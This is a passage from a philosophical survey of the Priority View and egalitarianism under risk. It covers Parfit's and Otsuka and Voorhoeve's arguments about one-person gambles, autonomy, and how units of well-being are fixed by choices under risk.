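A prioritarian chooses 140 in every case, while an egalitarian chooses it only where the alternative contains inequality. In the last case, the egalitarian rejects the unequal state even though it is expectably better for everyone. So egalitarians must also give up the Probabilistic Principle of Personal Good, as Parfit points out. Before the coin fell, it would be rational for self-interested people on both sides to choose the unequal state. Parfit thinks this tells us little about morality, because self-interested people with equal chances of being anyone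 are bound to choose something close to utilitarianism.

This egalitarian view does not distinguish Jack's gamble from the one he shares with Jill, so the chapter adds a concern for inequality in people's expected levels. Both views now have two parts, and Parfit leaves open how to balance the two parts of his. He claims that the Priority View is simpler than most egalitarian views, and it is still simpler in one respect, because it needs no measure of inequality. But we can no longer apply it with only a single function and a list of levels.

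Andrew Williams has proposed an intermediate view, which the chapter describes in a note. On his view, we give priority to the worse off only when people's claims compete, and otherwise do what is expectably best for each person. This gives the verdict Otsuka and Voorhoeve want in all four cases, and it need not favour levelling down, since nobody has a claim to that. But the ranking is no longer separable. The view also faces McKerlie's question. If a benefit to someone at 100 has special importance because of how badly off she is, why should it have that importance only when someone else wants a benefit too?

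### When people can choose for themselves

The one-person cases are most troubling when we imagine overruling somebody. Parfit considers Dick, who will become either severely or slightly disabled, with equal probability. One treatment would partly cure the severe condition. A second would wholly cure the slight one, which would benefit him slightly more. Rabinowicz writes that prudence and prioritarian morality show "a striking divergence" here. If Dick is conscious and asks for the second treatment, it may seem absurd to say that he has chosen wrongly.

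Parfit replies that a prioritarian can have other moral beliefs. She can think that the first treatment would make the outcome expectably better, and also that we should respect Dick's autonomy and do as he asks. Dick doesn't have to choose what makes the outcome best when only his own life is at stake, just as he may be free to damage his own health. If he is unconscious and we don't know what he would want, Parfit thinks we should be more cautious on his behalf than he would need to be himself. He adds that Dick could rationally choose the first treatment, because it has an even chance of actually being better for him and would help him when he was much worse off.

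*Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defence* accepts that our judgement should change between one-person and many-person cases, and argues that this is because autonomy is relevant only in one-person cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve deny that their judgement about the single patient depends on autonomy, and can support this by supposing that we know nothing about her own outlook. The article replies that this supposition commits them to controversial assumptions, including that well-being consists in an objective list of goods.

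Autonomy explains why we should let Dick take the gamble, but it does less to explain why we should take it for Cathy, a child whose parents choose for her. The only question in her case is what is good for her, and a prioritarian has to say, as Porter does, that avoiding the worst future is more important. Arneson (2014) defends the Priority View, combined with simple act consequentialism, against Otsuka and Voorhoeve. Simple act consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences, so this combination rules out Parfit's suggestion that Dick may choose a worse outcome for himself.

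Roger Crisp published an early defence of the Priority View in 2011. In *Reply to Crisp* (2011), Otsuka and Voorhoeve answered that he had not engaged with their central claim, and that an example he offered in support of priority supported their critique instead. They later listed him among those who reject their conclusion about one-person gambles, along with Parfit, Porter, Rabinowicz and several others.

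Segall's *In defense of priority (and equality)* argues that prioritarians can escape the objection, because the Priority View gives attractive recommendations in both kinds of case, but that those who accept these recommendations can no longer use the Levelling-Down Objection. The gamble between 100 and 200 shows why someone might think so. Choosing 140 is expectably better for no one, so a prioritarian who chooses it can't complain that equality is sometimes good for no one. But Parfit's objection doesn't rely on that complaint. Choosing 140 would actually benefit the gambler if she would otherwise have been at 100, whereas levelling down is certain to benefit nobody.

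*Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O'Brien 2026) extends the comparison to people who might have existed. It discusses a case of Otsuka's in which one outcome seems better than another. Prioritarians can explain this judgement, but egalitarians, including Otsuka himself, seem unable to.

### What fixes the size of a benefit?

The gamble is an objection only if an expected 150 is better for her than a certain 140, which depends on what the units mean. Parfit says that each unit is an equal benefit, but he doesn't say how we could tell. *Equality versus Priority* defines the units by choices under risk. One prospect has a higher expected level for a person if she would prefer it for her own sake after calm, rational and fully informed deliberation.

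We can assign the levels 100 and 200 to two of a person's possible lives. We then assign 150 to a third life if, after deliberating in this way, she would be indifferent between having it for certain and having equal chances of the first two. If she is cautious about money or years, the numbers already reflect that caution, so she can't also be cautious about well-being. Someone who chooses a certain 140 for her over the gamble is then choosing what she would reject on reflection, which makes Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection much stronger. If we fix the units in some other way, she might rationally prefer the certain 140, as Parfit thinks Dick could rationally prefer the smaller expected benefit.

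These units come from a tradition in economics. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved a theorem about individual and social preferences that all obey the standard axioms for choice under risk. If society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then social preferences must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If we treat people impartially and measure their utilities on a common scale, the weights are equal and the result looks utilitarian. The theorem depends on a premise about everyone's prospects, so Parfit's rejection of the Probabilistic Principle of Personal Good matters here. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome went further and suggested that amounts of good may get their meaning from how we weigh a person's good under risk.

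The difficulty for prioritarians is that we can turn their view into utilitarianism by changing the scale. Take the reciprocal formula and replace each level *w* with

300 − 20,000/*w*.

On the new scale, 100 and 200 stay the same, but 140 becomes 157.1. A utilitarian who uses this scale prefers the equal state, with everyone at 157.1, to the unequal one, with an average of 150. The prioritarian has the same preference on the old scale, and the two agree about every other choice for a fixed population. We can say that they hold different views only if some fact makes the old numbers the right ones.

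Choices under risk could supply such a fact. Suppose that after deliberation our gambler would be indifferent between the gamble and the life that Parfit's scale puts at 133.3. Then that life is really at 150, the life we called 140 is at 157.1, and choosing it for her is simply choosing the better prospect. Mathematically, a prioritarian could still apply a concave function to the corrected levels. But Hilary Greaves argued in "Antiprioritarianism" (2015) that the intuition behind priority does not support this further weighting. When we feel that a benefit matters more to someone badly off, we are not thinking about units defined by gambles.

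Parfit replies that doubts of this kind would undermine egalitarians equally. He is right about sceptics who see no distinction between the size of a benefit and how much it improves the outcome, but his reply is less successful against someone who fixes the units by one-person gambles. An egalitarian can accept those units, follow them whenever there is no inequality, and still rank the unequal state below one with everyone at 140. Her view remains distinct because it can depend on how people compare, and putting each person's level on a new scale can't remove that dependence. If a prioritarian accepts the same units and agrees that we should follow them in one-person cases, her function has to be a straight line, which makes her a utilitarian.

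She therefore needs some other way to tell when two benefits are equal. We seem able to judge this without thinking about gambles, as when we say that a year of painful illness is about as bad for one person as for another. But Parfit thinks these comparisons are rough. If they are, we may be unable to tell whether someone who chooses 140 for the gambler gives priority to her worse future or merely thinks 140 is too low a number for a life at that level.
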